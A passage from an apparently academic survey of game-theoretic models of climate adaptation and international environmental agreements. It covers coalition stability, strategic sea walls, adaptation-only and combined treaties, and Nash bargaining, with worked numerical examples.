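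Heuson and colleagues conclude that governments should settle emissions cuts before adaptation where they can, though they expect this to be difficult in practice. Their model has a single period, so it leaves out an important harm from waiting, the flooding people suffer while governments negotiate. The result therefore supports pushing ahead with emissions cuts much more strongly than it supports delaying a dike that a city already needs.

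### When some countries cooperate and others do not

Most climate cooperation includes only some countries. Breton and Sbragia (2016), in *Adaptation to climate change*, study a group of countries that jointly choose their adaptation and emissions, while other countries each act alone. They take the group's membership as given and do not examine whether any member would want to leave.

The running example with four countries, two of them cooperating, shows the pattern.

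| | Adaptation | Emissions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating country, late adaptation | 1.143 | 0.429 | 0.020 |
| Country acting alone, late adaptation | 1.143 | 0.714 | 0.265 |
| Cooperating country, early adaptation | 1.291 | 0.462 | 0.004 |
| Country acting alone, early adaptation | 1.253 | 0.722 | 0.220 |

All four countries adapt equally when adaptation comes late, but when it comes early, the two that cooperate build the highest walls. They coordinate, so each considers the combined effect of both walls on the outsiders, which is larger than any outsider could achieve alone. All four countries end up worse off than with late adaptation.

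Breton and Sbragia find that early adaptation raises costs for both groups throughout their model. If enough other countries are cooperating, outsiders can do better than they would under full cooperation. Early adaptation reduces that advantage but does not always remove it.

When adaptation is late and the cooperating countries set their emissions before the outsiders do, they gain at the outsiders' expense, just as they do without adaptation, and total costs across all countries rise. If the cooperating countries also set their adaptation first, they adapt less than the outsiders, which is the reverse of the pattern in the table. Total costs are again higher with early adaptation than with late adaptation.

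Breton and Sbragia recommend that countries decide on adaptation and emissions together. This advice is hard to follow literally for a dike, which has to be in place before the water arrives. In the model, the important question is whether a finished wall can influence emissions that others have yet to choose. Announcing both policies on the same day would achieve little if one were already fixed and the other could still be revised.

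### A leader that benefits its follower

Commitment does harm in these models because the other countries' cuts are strategic substitutes. Eisenack and Kähler instead study a follower that has a negative υ and can still adapt after the leader has moved. This follower matches the leader's cuts, so the leader has a reason to commit to emitting less.

The matching example from the previous section, in which each country emits 0.8 and has welfare of −0.32, shows how this works. If B can fix its emissions before A chooses, its best choice is 0.68. A then emits 0.76, and both countries adapt 1.44 instead of 1.6. B's welfare rises to −0.312 and A's to −0.267. A gains several times as much as B, but going first is still in B's own interest.

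B could try to achieve the same thing with its wall. Building a wall of 1.486 instead of 1.6 would leave B more exposed and so commit it to lower emissions, and A would respond by emitting less. Both would again be better off than at −0.32. However, once emissions were settled, B would want a wall of about 1.56, and A knows that B could add to the one it has. A low wall is therefore a weak commitment. Closing power stations is probably a stronger one, although a later government can reopen some of them or build new ones.

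Eisenack and Kähler also let countries choose whether to lead, in emissions, in adaptation, in both or in neither. The result depends on υ:

- If υ is positive in one country and negative in the other, the country with the positive υ leads. Both gain, and they emit less and spend less on adaptation.
- If υ is negative in both, every equilibrium has some form of leadership and leaves both better off than if they had moved at the same time.
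- If υ is positive in both, no leader emerges and the countries end up at the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

The last result applies only when countries are free to choose the order of their decisions. Countries with a positive υ would then not let a neighbour gain an advantage by moving first, which would remove the danger of strategic walls. If they have to build early for engineering reasons, they are back in the two-stage game. The more hopeful results still depend on a negative υ, which may be rare.

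### Which adaptation really comes first

Some adaptation has to come early. Breton and Sbragia give flood warning systems as an example of proactive adaptation, and dikes, relocated towns and new reservoirs are also proactive. Other measures, such as emergency shelters, sandbags, back-up power and repairs to damaged buildings, can wait until the flood has arrived, so they do not commit a country to anything. The strategic models therefore apply to only part of what governments spend on adaptation.

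Even for dikes, it is hard to say whether adaptation comes before or after emissions. Greenhouse gases accumulate, and governments make decisions about both emissions and defences every year. A dike finished in 2030 comes after the emissions of the 1990s and before those of 2050. Breton and Sbragia acknowledge that the distinction between anticipating climate change and reacting to it becomes less clear once time is taken into account.

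Bayramoglu and colleagues leave the adaptation-first order out of their treaty model because, they say, it does not fit the history of climate policy. This is a fair description of the early negotiations. Heuson and colleagues recall that adaptation was close to taboo in the climate talks of the 1990s, when governments concentrated on emissions. They also think the order has since begun to reverse. After the Copenhagen conference of 2009 failed to produce strong commitments on emissions, many countries drew up adaptation plans, and adaptation became more prominent in the negotiations. Theorists have also continued to study the adaptation-first order. In *An Adaptation-Mitigation Game*, Borrero and Rubio (2021) build a treaty model in which countries adapt before they choose emissions.

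The historical objection is weaker than it looks, because the commitment effect can arise whenever a durable defence lowers its owner's marginal damage while other countries still have emissions to decide, even if adaptation did not come first in history. Many dikes are durable and lower marginal damage in this way, and countries will still be deciding their emissions for decades. It is more doubtful that any single project is large enough to change what other countries emit. A dike around one city removes only a small part of a country's exposure to heat, drought and storms, and foreign governments would have to notice the difference and plan their own cuts around it.

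## Treaties that limit emissions only

In most treaty models, members agree on emissions and each country decides for itself how much to adapt. Adaptation then affects membership in two opposite ways. A protected country gains less when its partners cut emissions, so the treaty is worth less to it. But well-protected countries also have less reason to make deep cuts, so the treaty requires less and a country saves less by leaving. Bayramoglu and colleagues liken the second effect to an older finding that treaties attract more members when they require only modest cuts.

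### Cheaper adaptation and the gain from leaving

In the running example, when a country adapts as well as it can, it behaves as though the weight on climate damage were lower, and the cheaper adaptation is, the lower the weight. The table shows how a treaty among three countries changes as the weight falls.

| Weight on damage after adapting | Gain per country from a treaty of all three | One country's gain from leaving it |
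|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.400 |
| 1/2 | 0.262 | 0.267 |
| 1/4 | 0.226 | 0.137 |
| 1/8 | 0.140 | 0.050 |

As damage matters less, the gain from leaving the treaty falls at every step. The gain from the treaty itself rises at first and then falls. It starts low because countries that face very severe damage already cut emissions deeply out of self-interest, so a treaty adds little.

Benchekroun, Marrouch and Ray Chaudhuri, in *Adaptation technology and free-riding incentives in international environmental agreements*, find the same pattern in a more general model. A country's damage is ωE²/2 − aE, so each unit of adaptation lowers marginal damage by a fixed amount, and adaptation costs ca²/2. Every country chooses a = E/c, which makes the curvature term υ equal to ω − 1/c. They assume that υ is positive, so leakage remains. They measure free-riding as a country's welfare if it leaves the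 treaty minus its welfare as a member. When adaptation becomes more efficient (c falls), a country gains less by leaving a treaty that includes everyone, and the total gain from cooperation can also rise.

In every row of the table, a country still gains by leaving the treaty, even where it gains less. Borrero and Rubio point out that Benchekroun and colleagues do not settle whether a treaty of all countries could be stable. It could not be stable without some further penalty for leaving. Finus and colleagues prove that a stable treaty has at most two members when benefits and costs are quadratic, υ is positive and all countries move at once.

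The result matters more if something else also discourages countries from leaving. Benchekroun and colleagues include a fixed penalty for staying out, such as a border tax or a loss of reputation. In the three-country example, a penalty of 0.06 would stop countries from leaving the treaty when the weight on damage is 1/8. At a weight of 1/4, the penalty would need to be more than twice as large. Adaptation may therefore make modest trade sanctions sufficient where they would otherwise fail.

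Adaptation can also make a small treaty possible. With four countries and γ = 1/4, leakage makes every treaty unstable if nobody can adapt. If all four can adapt at δ = 1/4, two of them can form a stable treaty. Each member has welfare of 0.020, compared with zero without a treaty. The treaty achieves 43 per cent of the total gain from full cooperation. A third country's welfare would fall from 0.265 to 0.160 if it joined, so it stays out.

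### All-or-nothing choices

Barrett's *Dikes versus Windmills*, which first circulated in 2008 and appeared in a journal in 2020, treats cutting emissions and adapting as all-or-nothing choices for each country. In the 2008 version, as Borrero and Rubio describe it, some poor countries are unable to adapt. Barrett finds that adaptation improves the prospects for a treaty, but a numerical exercise suggests that it helps little when there is much to gain from cooperation.

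A simplified version with ten identical countries shows why membership can grow. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country 10 and is worth 4 to every country, including the one that cuts. Two countries would not agree to cut, since each would pay 10 for a benefit of 8. Three would, because each would get 12. If one of the three left, the other two would stop cutting, so the leaver would lose its net gain of 2. A four-country treaty fails because a member could leave and still benefit from the other three countries' cuts.

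If all ten countries have adapted and each cut is worth only 2.4 to each of them, a group of four would no longer find it worthwhile to cut, but a group of five would. The stable treaty grows from three members to five. In this version, adaptation never makes the treaty smaller, as long as cuts are still worthwhile when all ten countries cooperate.

The larger treaty produces a smaller total gain for the ten countries. With three members the gain is 90 out of a possible 300, and with five it is 70 out of a possible 140. The larger treaty achieves a greater share of the possible gain mainly because adaptation has reduced the amount available.

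### Matched cuts and larger treaties

Bayramoglu and colleagues offer a more optimistic argument that depends on υ being negative. They use the two-stage treaty game with any number of identical countries, each of which also sets its own adaptation. If one member leaves, the others stay in the treaty and adjust their emissions. Bayramoglu and colleagues call this the weakest possible punishment for leaving, so the model is designed to make stable treaties hard to achieve.

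As a treaty gains members, total emissions fall and every country adapts less, whether or not it has signed. If υ is negative, the remaining outsiders also cut their emissions more. Leaving the treaty then harms a country more than it would in the basic game, because the remaining members cut less, countries adapt more in response to the higher emissions, and the extra protection leads them all to emit even more.

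Bayramoglu and colleagues prove that a stable treaty always exists when υ is zero or negative. They could not determine its size in general, so they analysed two specific payoff functions. In both, a negative υ gives a treaty of at least three countries. They then ran simulations with ten countries and a range of parameter values.

| Run | Sign of υ with adaptation | Valid cases | Members without adaptation, as reported | Members with adaptation |
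|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | 2,620 | 3 | 3 in 2,616 cases, 10 in 4 |
| 2 | Negative | 18,676 | 2 | 3 in all cases |
| 3 | Negative | 3,967 | 2 | 3 in 3,961 cases, 10 in 6 |
| 4 | Positive | 1,701 | 2 | None in 1,596 cases, 2 in 105 |

The first three runs contain 25,263 cases with a negative υ, and all ten countries sign in only ten of them. This proportion depends on which parameter values the simulations covered, so it is not a probability, but it shows that matched cuts alone are far from enough to get all ten countries to sign.

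Full membership also achieves less than it might seem to. The next table shows the ten countries' average total payoff in the first run.

| Cases | Can countries adapt? | No treaty | Stable treaty | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,616 cases with three members | No | 2,573 | 3,872 | 13,540 |
| | Yes | 11,586 | 11,731 | 14,290 |
| 4 cases with ten members | No | 2,801 | 4,216 | 14,742 |
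| | Yes | 14,646 | 14,847 | 14,847 |

In the four successful cases, the treaty raises total welfare by 201, or 1.4 per cent. If nobody could adapt, a three-member treaty with the same parameters would have added 1,415. The gain is smaller with adaptation because adaptation has already delivered nearly all of the available welfare before anyone signs.

The effect on emissions is much larger. Total cuts in the four cases average 5.65, compared with 1.42 under the three-member treaty that forms without adaptation. In the other 2,616 cases, the treaty has three members either way, and adaptation lowers average total cuts from 1.25 to 0.37. The larger treaty would therefore matter a great deal to someone who cares about emissions for reasons the model leaves out, even though the countries themselves gain little from it.

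The 2018 journal version keeps the central claim that large treaties can form. According to Finus and colleagues, it allows a stable treaty of any size from three countries to all of them when functions are quadratic and υ is negative. But in their own analysis, when there are seven or more countries, a stable treaty includes either exactly three or all of them. The three-member treaty is stable even when full membership is too, so countries could get stuck at three although all would be better off if everyone signed.

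### When adaptation shrinks a treaty

The fourth run's results without adaptation conflict with the working paper's own stability condition. In that run, two countries sign in every case without adaptation and none sign in 1,596 cases with it, which makes adaptation appear to destroy treaties. But with ten countries and the costs used in the run, the condition allows a two-member treaty only if the curvature of the benefit from cuts is below about 130, and the run covers values from 100 to 900.

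The condition gives a two-member treaty in 63 cases without adaptation and 105 with it, so adaptation makes treaties slightly more common. With these quadratic functions, adaptation can never break up a two-member treaty when all countries move at once. Stability in that case depends on the number of countries and on the curvature relative to the cost of cutting emissions, and adaptation reduces the curvature.

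Adaptation can reduce the number of countries that join a treaty if members set their emissions before outsiders do. When members move first, staying outside is less attractive, and Finus and colleagues find that more countries join if outsiders respond strongly to members' emissions. Adaptation weakens that response, so it removes part of the reason to join.

In the earlier example with three countries, where treaty members lead, all three sign when the weight on damage is 1/2. Adapting at δ = 1/2 lowers that weight to 1/4, and only two sign. Total emissions rise from 0.55 to 1.46, but the three countries' combined welfare also rises, from 0.55 to 0.57.

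The effect of leadership reverses when υ is negative. In that case, members that move first cut emissions more and everyone gains, but outsiders gain most, which makes staying out more attractive. In one simulation by Finus and colleagues, all 100 countries sign when everyone moves at once, but only three sign when members move first.

### How much the large treaties achieve

Finus, who also co-wrote the earlier papers, and two colleagues test whether adaptation overturns the paradox of cooperation. They compare the percentage by which welfare would rise if all countries cooperated fully with the percentage by which it rises under the stable treaty. The paradox would fail if both were large.

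The simulations involve 100 countries. In the base case with a negative υ, full cooperation would raise welfare by 176 per cent, but the stable treaty has three members and raises welfare by 0.21 per cent. In six other cases, all 100 countries sign, but the treaty raises welfare by about 0.01 per cent in two of them and by even less in the other four.

The pattern is similar when υ is positive. In one case, full cooperation would raise welfare by 136 per cent, while a treaty of two countries raises it by 0.79 per cent. If members lead, three countries sign and welfare rises by 1.89 per cent. As outsiders' responses become steeper, more countries sign when members lead, until all 100 do, but by then full cooperation adds almost nothing to welfare.

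Percentages like these depend on how well countries do without a treaty. Adaptation raises that starting point, so a low percentage could still represent a large absolute gain. But in the payoffs from Bayramoglu and colleagues' first run, the absolute gain from a treaty also falls, which suggests that the higher starting point doesn't explain the low percentages.

Finus and colleagues found one exception. If adaptation made emissions cuts more valuable, a treaty could include every country and achieve a great deal. They consider such a relationship unlikely. In an extensive search of the literature, they found only one study that claimed to show it, on flood prevention along the Ganges and Brahmaputra rivers.

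### How good adaptation would have to be

Borrero and Rubio ask how much protection adaptation must offer before every country will sign. In their model, damage is (d − a)E, the same form as in the matching example, so υ is negative. They define the effectiveness of adaptation as the largest share of marginal damage that it can remove. With N countries, where N is at least seven, a treaty of all of them is stable only if effectiveness is at least

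(N² − 3N) / (N² − 3N + 4).

The threshold is 94.59 per cent for ten countries and 99.96 per cent for 100. Below it, the stable treaty has three members. Borrero and Rubio regard these levels as unrealistic because adaptation that good would nearly solve the climate problem without a treaty.

An example with their functions helps to explain the threshold. Let ten countries each have welfare

e − e²/2 − (0.098 − a)E − ca²/2.

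The two columns differ only in the cost of adaptation.

| | c = 105 | c = 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal damage removed when there is no treaty | 96.9% | 92.0% |
| Each country's emissions without a treaty | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| Each country's emissions in a full treaty | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Gain per country from a full treaty | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| One country's gain from leaving a full treaty | −0.0001 | 0.012 |

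When c is 105, the full treaty is only just stable. If one country left, the other nine would raise their emissions from 0.42 to 0.89 each. Total emissions would rise from 4.2 to 9.0, enough to deter any country from leaving.

The remaining members react so strongly because they have two almost equally good ways to deal with the climate. They can cut emissions deeply, or they can emit freely and protect themselves almost completely. A single departure is enough to move them from one towards the other. Because the options are so close in value, a treaty that moves countries between them cannot raise welfare much. Here it cuts emissions by 58 per cent but adds only 0.008 to each country's welfare.

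Climate damage is about eight times higher under the treaty than without it. Countries use adaptation to remove 96.9 per cent of the marginal damage when they act alone but only 41 per cent when they cooperate, because lower emissions make adaptation less worthwhile. They save more on adaptation than they lose from the extra damage and the lower output. Borrero and Rubio show that when adaptation is highly effective, damage can rise as more countries join the treaty, even though every country's welfare also rises.

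If adaptation costs 5 per cent more, full cooperation becomes over three times as valuable, but the full treaty is no longer stable. Only three countries sign, and they achieve about 1 per cent of the available gain.

The range of costs that supports full membership also narrows quickly as the number of countries grows. In this example, c must be between 100 and about 105.1, while with 100 countries it must be between 10,000 and about 10,004.1. At the bottom of the range, the model stops having an ordinary joint optimum and cooperating countries would go to one extreme or the other, so the large treaties exist only very close to that point.

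The 2022 journal version compares treaties in which members coordinate only their emissions, only their adaptation, or both. Borrero and Rubio find that coordinating both gives the same result as coordinating emissions alone. When identical members raise their adaptation together, the effects of one member's adaptation on another cancel out, as they did in the two-country example with walls built first. The order of the decisions doesn't matter for these treaties either. A treaty on adaptation alone can have between three and six members, or all countries if effectiveness is extremely high (at least 99.95 per cent with 100 countries).

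### A different damage function

The results so far come mainly from models in which adaptation subtracts from either total emissions or the harm done by each tonne. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements: Adaptation and Complementarity* (Rubio, 2018) shows how much this assumption matters by comparing two models in which countries first choose emissions and then adapt. In both, damage rises linearly with emissions for a given level of adaptation, and countries match one another's cuts.

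When adaptation subtracts from marginal damage, the only stable treaty has three members, however large the gains from full cooperation. When adaptation instead reduces marginal damage multiplicatively, participation increases with those gains. This second result reverses the paradox of cooperation, in which participation falls as the gains rise, and it doesn't require adaptation and emissions cuts to be complements.

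Rubio's result limits how far the pessimistic findings can be generalised. Finus and colleagues show that the paradox survives adaptation when functions are quadratic, and Borrero and Rubio derive an exact threshold for one kind of linear damage, but neither result rules out large and valuable treaties under every plausible damage function. The optimistic findings are also hard to generalise. A negative υ produces a treaty of three countries in one of Rubio's models and potentially a much larger one in the other, so knowing that countries would match one another's cuts would not be enough to predict how many would sign.

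Choosing between the two forms by intuition is hard. An early-warning system might prevent a certain share of the deaths from each storm, which seems multiplicative, but a second system would probably prevent a smaller share of the remaining deaths.

There is also little direct evidence on how countries respond to one another. Finus and colleagues found no estimates of the slope of these responses in the large economic models of climate change. Some statistical studies find that countries or regions with stricter environmental standards have neighbours with stricter standards too. But these studies cover various environmental problems and leave out adaptation. They attribute the pattern mainly to political pressure, the spread of cleaner technology and trade, any of which could lead countries to match one another's cuts even if υ were positive.

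## Treaties that also set adaptation

If countries build sea walls before choosing their emissions, they may all do better under a treaty that sets the height of the walls, even though each wall protects only its owner. A higher wall leads a country to emit more, which harms the others, and a country acting alone ignores that harm when it builds.

Breton and Sbragia (2019), in *The Impact of Adaptation on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, model climate treaties as a three-stage game. Countries decide whether to join, then invest in adaptation, then emit, and they can't change their adaptation once it is in place. Members of an emissions-only treaty choose their emissions jointly and their adaptation individually. An adaptation-only treaty reverses this, and members of a combined treaty choose both jointly.

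Countries choose their emissions in the last stage. Outsiders and members of an adaptation-only treaty consider only the damage they suffer themselves, while members of the other two treaties also consider the damage to one another. When countries build their walls in the earlier stage, they all foresee these emissions. Members that choose their walls jointly also consider the harm each member's wall does to the others.

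### Two countries, then four

The table applies the three treaties to the running example, with γ = δ = 1/4 and walls built first.

| Treaty between A and B | Each adapts | Each emits | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.820 | 0.803 | 0.639 |
| Adaptation only | 0.714 | 0.786 | 0.643 |
| Emissions only | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Both | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Under the adaptation-only treaty, A and B build lower walls than they would without it, and the lower walls commit both to lower emissions. The treaty captures about 15 per cent of the available gain. The emissions-only treaty already reaches the joint optimum, so adding adaptation to it brings no further gain.

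With four countries, some stay outside.

| Treaty among four countries | Members | A member's welfare | An outsider's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −0.022 | −0.09 |
| Adaptation only | 3 | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.09 |
| Emissions only | 2 | 0.006 | 0.239 | 0.49 |
| Both | 2 | 0.004 | 0.220 | 0.45 |
| Full cooperation | 4 | 0.333 | – | 1.33 |

The adaptation-only treaty attracts the most members because it requires little of them, and it achieves the least. Under the combined treaty, the two members jointly use their walls to push emissions cuts onto the two outsiders. The outsiders respond by building higher walls, and all four countries end up slightly worse off than under the emissions-only treaty.

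### A hundred countries

Breton and Sbragia reach much more hopeful results with 50 or 100 countries. They use the same welfare function, apart from the units, but make adaptation far cheaper. In the table, δ is γ divided by 312, whereas the two are equal in the running example. Costs include damage, adaptation and the production given up to cut emissions.

| Weight on damage (γ) | Members, adaptation only | Fall in total cost | Members, both | Fall in total cost |
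|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11 | under 0.1% | 2 | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 34 | 0.8% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.39 | 76 | 27% | 66 | 39% |
| 1.6 | 93 | 85% | 91 | 88% |
| 6.25 | 98 | 98% | 98 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 99.9% | 100 | 99.9% |

As the weight on damage increases, more countries join the treaty and the gain from cooperation grows. This is the opposite of Barrett's paradox, in which large treaties form only when they have little to achieve.

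Treaties grow because each country raises or lowers its wall when the others do. In the row where γ is 0.39, walls are so cheap that, without a treaty, each country protects itself against 99.8 per cent of total emissions. Emissions then settle just above the level that the walls can handle, and if every country lowered its wall by one unit, the total would fall by 0.975 of a unit. A lower total makes a high wall less useful, so if 99 countries each lowered their walls by one unit, the last would lower its own by about 0.97. The same process runs in reverse when one of the 76 members of the adaptation-only treaty leaves. The others build higher walls and total emissions rise by about 0.7, which is large given that no single country can emit more than 1.

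Emissions-only treaties get no such help. Breton and Sbragia prove that, for any set of finished walls, at most two countries will keep to an agreement on emissions. They apply the same limit to treaties signed before building, but the proof doesn't cover these, because a country that leaves at that point changes what everyone builds. In the example with γ at 0.39, solving all three stages gives an emissions-only treaty of four countries. Breton and Sbragia report no such treaty, because they let a member's emissions depend on its own wall, whereas their earlier equations have all members emit the same amount. The correction matters little in practice, because the four-country treaty lowers total emissions by less than half a per cent.

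If adaptation comes at the same time as emissions or later, the combined treaty is also limited to two members. Breton and Sbragia therefore recommend including adaptation in treaties only where it needs advance investment.

In the simulations that produce large treaties, countries spend far more on adaptation than they would lose by ending their emissions. With γ at 0.39 and no treaty, each country spends 26.1 on adaptation, in the paper's units, but would lose only 2.5 by ceasing to emit altogether. No country stops, because one country's emissions are about a hundredth of the total. In the last row of the table, where all 100 countries sign, adaptation costs more than 1,800 times as much as ending emissions would. Real governments face nothing like these ratios. The simulations show that a treaty that also sets adaptation can work when countries are wasting enormous sums on it, but such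 a treaty plays a much smaller role in the four-country example, where adaptation is more expensive.

### Other ways for walls to reduce damage

Rohrer and Rubio (2023), in *The Strategic Role of Adaptation in International Environmental Agreements*, keep the three stages but assume that adaptation removes a share of the damage. They published the journal version in 2024. In the form that Breton and Sbragia's survey gives, a country's welfare is

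e(2 − e) − γ(1 − βa/(a + 1))E² − δa,

where β is the largest share of damage that adaptation can remove. The table compares the reported sizes of stable treaties when countries build first. It includes Borrero and Rubio's model, in which adaptation takes a fixed amount off the harm from each unit of emissions.

| Damage | Emissions only | Adaptation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ(E − a)² (Breton and Sbragia) | At most 2 | Up to all | Up to all |
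| γ(1 − βa/(a + 1))E² (Rohrer and Rubio) | 2 | At most 3 | All |
| γ(ρ − a)E (Borrero and Rubio) | 3, or all if adaptation is nearly perfect | At most 6, or all if adaptation is nearly perfect | Same as emissions only |

Part of the difference comes from how walls change a country's reaction to other countries' emissions. In the first form, a wall lowers marginal damage, but marginal damage still rises at the rate 2γ, so a country behind a high wall reacts to extra emissions as strongly as one with no wall. In Rohrer and Rubio's form, protection lowers that rate too, so well-protected countries react weakly and an agreement on walls has less influence on total emissions. These reactions can't explain the whole difference, because in Borrero and Rubio's form countries with finished walls don't react to one another at all, yet an adaptation-only treaty can have more members than in Rohrer and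 Rubio's.

Rohrer and Rubio conclude that a combined treaty of all countries can be stable even when it raises welfare a great deal. According to the survey, it is the only stable combined treaty whatever the parameter values, but that cannot be true of the function above. If β is close to zero, adaptation does almost nothing and the model reduces to the basic emissions game, in which a country would leave a treaty of three when γ is 1/4. A country can also gain by leaving when adaptation works fairly well. With three countries, γ = 1/4, β = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, a country gets 0.386 in the full treaty and 0.444 by leaving it. The full treaty must therefore be stable only under conditions that the survey doesn't list.

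The survey also contradicts itself about who adapts more in Rohrer and Rubio's model. In one passage, members of a combined treaty adapt less than outsiders, and in another they adapt more. To find out which is right, start with a member and an outsider that have equal walls and ask which of them gains more by building higher. Provided that walls lower marginal damage and marginal damage rises with emissions, the answer is the same for both of the first two damage functions:

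- In an adaptation-only treaty, members build less than outsiders.
- In a combined treaty, members build more if at least two countries stay outside, and the same if only one does.
- In an emissions-only treaty among N countries, members build more only if fewer than (N − 1)/2 sign.

Members of a combined treaty cut emissions deeply, so they have the most to gain by building walls that shift some of those cuts onto outsiders. Members of an adaptation-only treaty have promised no cuts that they could shift, so the harm that each wall does to the other members matters more to them.

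### After the walls are built

A combined treaty requires its members to keep an emissions deal after they have built their walls. By then the earlier incentive to match is gone, because members can no longer change their walls in response to a departure. The two-member limit applies again, so a treaty of 66 countries would lose most of its members if they could reconsider their membership. Breton and Sbragia work out what would happen if members stopped coordinating their emissions altogether.

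| 100 countries, γ = 0.39 | Total emissions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 91.7 | 26.2 |
| Adaptation-only treaty, 76 members | 77.9 | 19.2 |
| Combined treaty, 66 members | 70.7 | 15.9 |
| The same treaty after the emissions deal collapses | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| Full cooperation | 7.4 | 2.3 |

The collapse does surprisingly little harm, because the members have already built lower walls than they would have without a treaty, and those lower walls keep their emissions down even when each country acts alone. Breton and Sbragia argue that if countries foresee the collapse from the start, they end up with the adaptation-only treaty, which still cuts average costs by 27 per cent.

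This resilience also depends on very cheap adaptation. In the two-country example, if A and B build the adaptation suited to the joint optimum and then abandon their emissions deal, each country's welfare falls from 0.667 to 0.642. Without any treaty it would have been 0.639, so they keep only about an eighth of the treaty's gain.

Rohrer and Rubio do not address renegotiation, according to the survey, but their combined treaty has the same weakness. Once the walls are built, the share of damage they remove is fixed, and countries are left with the ordinary emissions game with a lower weight on damage. At most two countries would keep to the deal. In the three-country example above, if all three had somehow signed and the emissions deal then collapsed completely, each country's welfare would fall from 0.386 to 0.219, compared with 0.218 with no treaty.

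Members might also break their agreement on adaptation. An adaptation-only treaty works by keeping walls low, but Auerswald and colleagues pointed out that a promise to build little is rarely credible. In the two-country example, A and B each build walls of 0.714 under the treaty, but once they have settled on emissions of 0.786 each, both would want walls of 0.786. Breton and Sbragia allow members to abandon their emissions cuts but not to raise their walls.

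If countries could strengthen their defences while choosing emissions, a promise to limit adaptation would not bind them. In the example with 100 countries, total emissions would be 88.9 instead of 77.9, and the average cost 24.7 instead of 19.2. An adaptation treaty would therefore need inspectors, or defences that are slow and expensive to extend. Some dikes may be, but a city can usually add more pumps and sandbags.

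### What real agreements require

No climate treaty sets a minimum or maximum amount of adaptation for its members. The 1992 climate convention commits all parties to cooperate in preparing for adaptation and to draw up plans for coasts, water and farming. Article 7 of the 2015 Paris Agreement sets a global goal of strengthening resilience and reducing vulnerability. Under it, each country must plan and carry out adaptation "as appropriate" and should report its priorities and needs. Breton and Sbragia acknowledge that nobody has yet observed an adaptation-only treaty.

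The Paris provisions also differ from the models in encouraging adaptation. Magnan (2016), in *Adaptation*, called adaptation an overlooked success of the Paris conference, arguing that even warming of 1.5 or 2°C is acceptable only if societies can adapt to it. In the game, by contrast, countries sign in order to limit adaptation. Under the combined treaty with 66 members, average adaptation is 23 per cent lower than with no treaty. A government would struggle to justify such a treaty to people on a flood plain, because it would limit their protection to preserve the country's incentive to cut emissions.

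The emissions side of the Paris Agreement doesn't match the models closely either. Members share a temperature target but choose their own contributions, and they do not maximise joint welfare. *International environmental agreements in the presence of adaptation and self-image* (Breton and Sbragia, 2024) models a treaty whose members commit to a common target without coordinating how they reach it. Adaptation does not increase participation in that model.

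### Sharing the knowledge behind adaptation

A treaty that promotes adaptation makes more sense when countries can share the benefits of that adaptation, as they can with research on drought-tolerant crops or flood forecasting. A country acting alone does too little of this research, just as it cuts emissions too little, because some of the benefit goes to other countries.

Masoudi and Zaccour (2017), in *Adapting to climate change*, study a treaty in which members pool their adaptation research and jointly choose how much to spend on it, while each country still sets its own emissions. A large treaty is possible, but total emissions rise as more countries join. Breton and Sbragia's adaptation-only treaty lowers emissions instead, because its members agree to adapt less. Whether the research treaty raises welfare depends on the parameters, since members are better protected but face more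 warming.

In other models, treaty members set emissions and research together, and some of their knowledge leaks to outsiders. Breton and Sbragia (2019) describe one such model, by Masoudi and Zaccour, in which treaties with many members are stable for some parameter values. Biancardi and Villani (2025), in *Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, find that both a treaty of all countries and a treaty of only a few can be stable. Where both are possible, countries could avoid settling for the smaller treaty by requiring a minimum number of ratifications before it takes effect. But leakage gives countries less reason to join, because outsiders receive some of the research for free.

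All these games treat pollution as a single period's emissions or something close to it. *Adaptation measures and stable international environmental agreements in a pollution dynamic game* (Biancardi and Maddalena, 2025) lets pollution build up over time and examines how shared research affects the size of stable treaties and the path of pollution. This is more realistic, but each country chooses its whole path of actions at the start and takes the other countries' paths as given. No country can therefore build defences early to change what others emit later, so the model cannot be used to test whether the commitment effect survives when governments revise their emissions and defences each year.

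## Unequal countries, bargaining and adaptation aid

Most of the treaties described so far are between identical countries. Real countries differ in how much climate change harms them and in how well they can protect themselves, which affects the terms each can demand. Rich countries also pay for some adaptation in poor ones, which changes what both sides want from an agreement.

### What each side can demand

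Economists often predict the outcome of a negotiation with the Nash bargaining solution. If two countries can pay each other freely, each gets what it would have without a deal, known as its fallback, plus half of the joint gain. Let T_A and T_B be the two fallbacks and V the highest total welfare that the countries can reach together. A then gets

T_A + ½(V − T_A − T_B).

Suppose again that only A can adapt in the running example. At the joint optimum, each country emits 0.571, compared with 0.818 for A and 0.636 for B when they act alone.

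| Only A can adapt | A's welfare | B's welfare | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 0.702 | 0.339 | 1.455 |
| Joint optimum, no payment | 0.653 | 0.490 | 1.143 |
| Joint optimum, B pays A 0.100 | 0.753 | 0.390 | 1.143 |

Without a payment, A would refuse the joint optimum, because it would have to make the larger cut and has less to gain from lower emissions. The joint gain is 0.102, so each country should end up 0.051 above its fallback. That requires B to pay A about 0.100.

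If neither country could adapt, a deal would give each of them 0.5. A's ability to adapt therefore lowers B's payoff by 0.110 when the two bargain, compared with 0.106 when they act alone. B is better off with a deal than without one, but the deal does not reduce its loss from A's walls.

If no money can change hands, B can compensate A through emissions instead. Under the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two countries' gains, A then emits 0.682 and B emits 0.472. A gets 0.732 and B gets 0.388, and together they still achieve 78 per cent of the possible gain.

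Either way, the exposed country pays the protected one. Li and Rus (2014), in *Adaptation to Climate Change and International Mitigation Agreements with Heterogeneous Countries*, find such payments hard to imagine, because the countries with the most to gain from a treaty are often the poorest. The Nash solution describes what countries can extract from one another, which may be far from fair. Climate finance mostly flows from rich countries to poor ones, so bargaining power alone can't explain it.

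### Preparing for the talks

The bargaining formula can also be written as

½(V + T_A − T_B).

A gains as much by lowering B's fallback as by raising its own by the same amount. If A can do either before the talks begin, it has a reason to, even if that reduces the total somewhat.

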